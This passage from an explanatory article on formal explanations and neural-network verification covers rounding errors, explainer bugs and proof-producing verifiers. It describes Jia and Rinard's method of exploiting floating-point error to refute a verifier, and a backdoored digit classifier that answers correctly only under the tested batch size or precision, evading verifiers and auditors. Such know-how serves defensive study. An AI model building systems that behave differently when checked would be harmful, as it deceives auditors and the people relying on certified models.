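*About the paper “Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers”*, a web page by the developers of the PyXAI library for explaining tree-based models, gives a good example. A model recommends a medicine to patients over 5 who are either at most 30 or unvaccinated. For an unvaccinated patient aged 25, "age is 25" is an errorless certificate, and a doctor may see nothing wrong with it. The wider certificate "over 5 and at most 30" shows that the model would also recommend the medicine for a six-year-old. A doctor who knows the medicine isn't for children would then have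 good reason to distrust the model.

### The computer may run a different function

Most verifiers treat a neural network as a function of exact real numbers. But the computer running the network rounds each result to a limited number of digits, so the order of its calculations can change the result. In the common 64-bit format, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0 because 2^53 + 1 is rounded to 2^53, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1.

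Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such errors to refute a verifier. The verifier had certified that small changes to certain images couldn't alter a network's output. In our terms, the empty set was a distance-restricted certificate for each image. Jia and Rinard took 32 images of digits and 32 small colour photos, and attacked each in three steps:

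1. Dim the image until the verifier can only just certify it.
2. Use the verifier to find the permitted input that comes closest to changing the output.
3. Make random changes of at most 0.0000002 per pixel to that input until the real software gives a different class.

Tests of five ways of running the networks covered 320 cases and found an exception in 82. One method, which is faster but makes larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

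Finding these exceptions requires a search, and the dimmed images were chosen to be fragile. But *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports similar violations for unaltered test images. Feature certificates may be more fragile than most robustness claims, because trimming can use up most of the safety margin. Jia and Rinard warn that requiring a fixed extra margin guarantees nothing in general, because a network's designer can scale its scores, and the errors with them, by any amount.

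A dishonest developer can make this problem much worse. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, added neurons to a digit classifier that compute sums like the ones above. If a sum differs from its value in the expected environment, the network switches to wrong answers. One of these networks, running on a graphics processor with the PyTorch library, classified 98.11% of the test images correctly when it processed ten at a time, but only 0.11% when it processed them one at a time.

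Szász and colleagues tried ten configurations of well-known verifiers on their networks. All ten caught the easiest trick but missed a network that misbehaves when the numerical precision changes and another that reacts to rare orders of addition. The second network, however, never misbehaved in the eight environments they tested.

Exact arithmetic inside the verifier wouldn't solve this, because the deployed network would still round. The verifier has to use the same precision, rounding and order of operations as the deployed network, which is realistic only if these never vary. Alternatively, Jia and Rinard suggest restricting a network's numbers to coarse steps so that rounding errors can't accumulate. The loan rule avoids this problem because it involves no rounding.

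Differences between software versions can also make the explained model differ from the deployed one. *Reliable XAI Explanations in Sudden Cardiac Death Prediction for Chagas Cardiomyopathy* (2026), a study of patients with heart disease caused by a parasite, required exact explanations for a model built with the XGBoost software. The public version of an existing explainer depended on an old release of XGBoost, and using that release could have changed the model's behaviour significantly. The researchers therefore wrote their own explainer for a newer release.

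Sampling methods are less affected by this problem because they query the program itself, so their estimates include the effects of rounding. Exceptions as rare as Jia and Rinard's would barely change an estimated error of 5% anyway. But a sample covers only the environment it was drawn in, so an auditor who sent images ten at a time to the network described above would see nothing wrong.

### Bugs in the tool

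Marques-Silva remarks that the guarantees of exact explainers matter only if someone can check the software for bugs. PyXAI, for example, mishandled ties when the trees in a random forest voted between two classes, so some of its supposedly exact explanations had exceptions. Its developers fixed the bug after other researchers reported it in 2025, and said that such cases seemed infrequent in practice.

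They rejected most of the other reported errors because the two sides defined explanations differently. PyXAI builds explanations from conditions such as "over 5", while its critics had tested sets of features. Many of the disputed explanations were errorless but, by the critics' definition, not minimal. For someone who only needs exactness, the tie-breaking bug was the serious error.

We can guard against bugs in a verifier by checking each answer instead of the whole program. If the verifier reports an exception, anyone can check it by running that input through the model. A report that no exception exists is harder to check, so *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes a version of the verifier Marabou that produces a proof as it runs.

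The proof follows the verifier's division into cases. For each final case, it gives multipliers that combine the network's equations into one that can't be true. In one example, the combined equation is

−2x₁ + 2x₂ − b = 0

where x₁ is at least 2, x₂ is at most 1 and b is at least 0. The left side is then at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2, so it can't equal 0, and this case contains no exception. A separate program, the proof checker, only has to confirm that the cases cover everything and repeat sums like this one. If rounding has spoiled the proof of a single case, a slower but more reliable solver can redo that case alone.

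A feature certificate needs only one proof, for the final set of features, even if trimming the set took hundreds of verifier calls. If that proof is valid, a mistake in an earlier call can't make the certificate inexact.

The main drawback is proof size. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), Isac, Refaeli and colleagues remove steps that the final proof doesn't use. This makes proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cuts checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification takes 7% to 20% longer.

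*PICID* (2025) describes a verifier that writes proofs in a standard format that an independent program can check. When no exception existed, verification took 1.18 to 1.6 times as long with this format as with Marabou's own. On three of four benchmarks, the independent checker confirmed every proof it finished checking, except for one query already known to be numerically unstable. Elsewhere, the process exposed flawed steps, as intended.

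The checker can have bugs too. Marabou's original checker was part of Marabou itself, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports the first formally certified checker for neural network verification. Certifying a checker is far easier than certifying a whole verifier. However, the proofs still concern exact numbers, so they don't cover rounding in the deployed network.

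For monotone classifiers, the explainer is simple enough to certify directly. In *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI*, Hurault and Marques-Silva (2023) used Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to prove the correctness of the algorithms in *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (2021). Those algorithms query the classifier as a black box, and their running time is proportional to the classifier's own. Hurault and Marques-Silva also extended the result to a larger family they call stable classifiers, and the code they extracted from the proofs scaled well in their experiments. *Certified Enumeration of AI Explanations* (Contet, Defourné and Hurault, 2025) covers certified methods for listing the explanations of monotone classifiers. These guarantees don't protect a user whose classifier isn't actually monotone.

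Software for ε-error explanations can also produce wrong results, such as the anchors that contradicted the instance they were meant to explain. But a claimed error rate is easier to check than a proof, because anyone who can query the classifier can sample new completions and count the exceptions.
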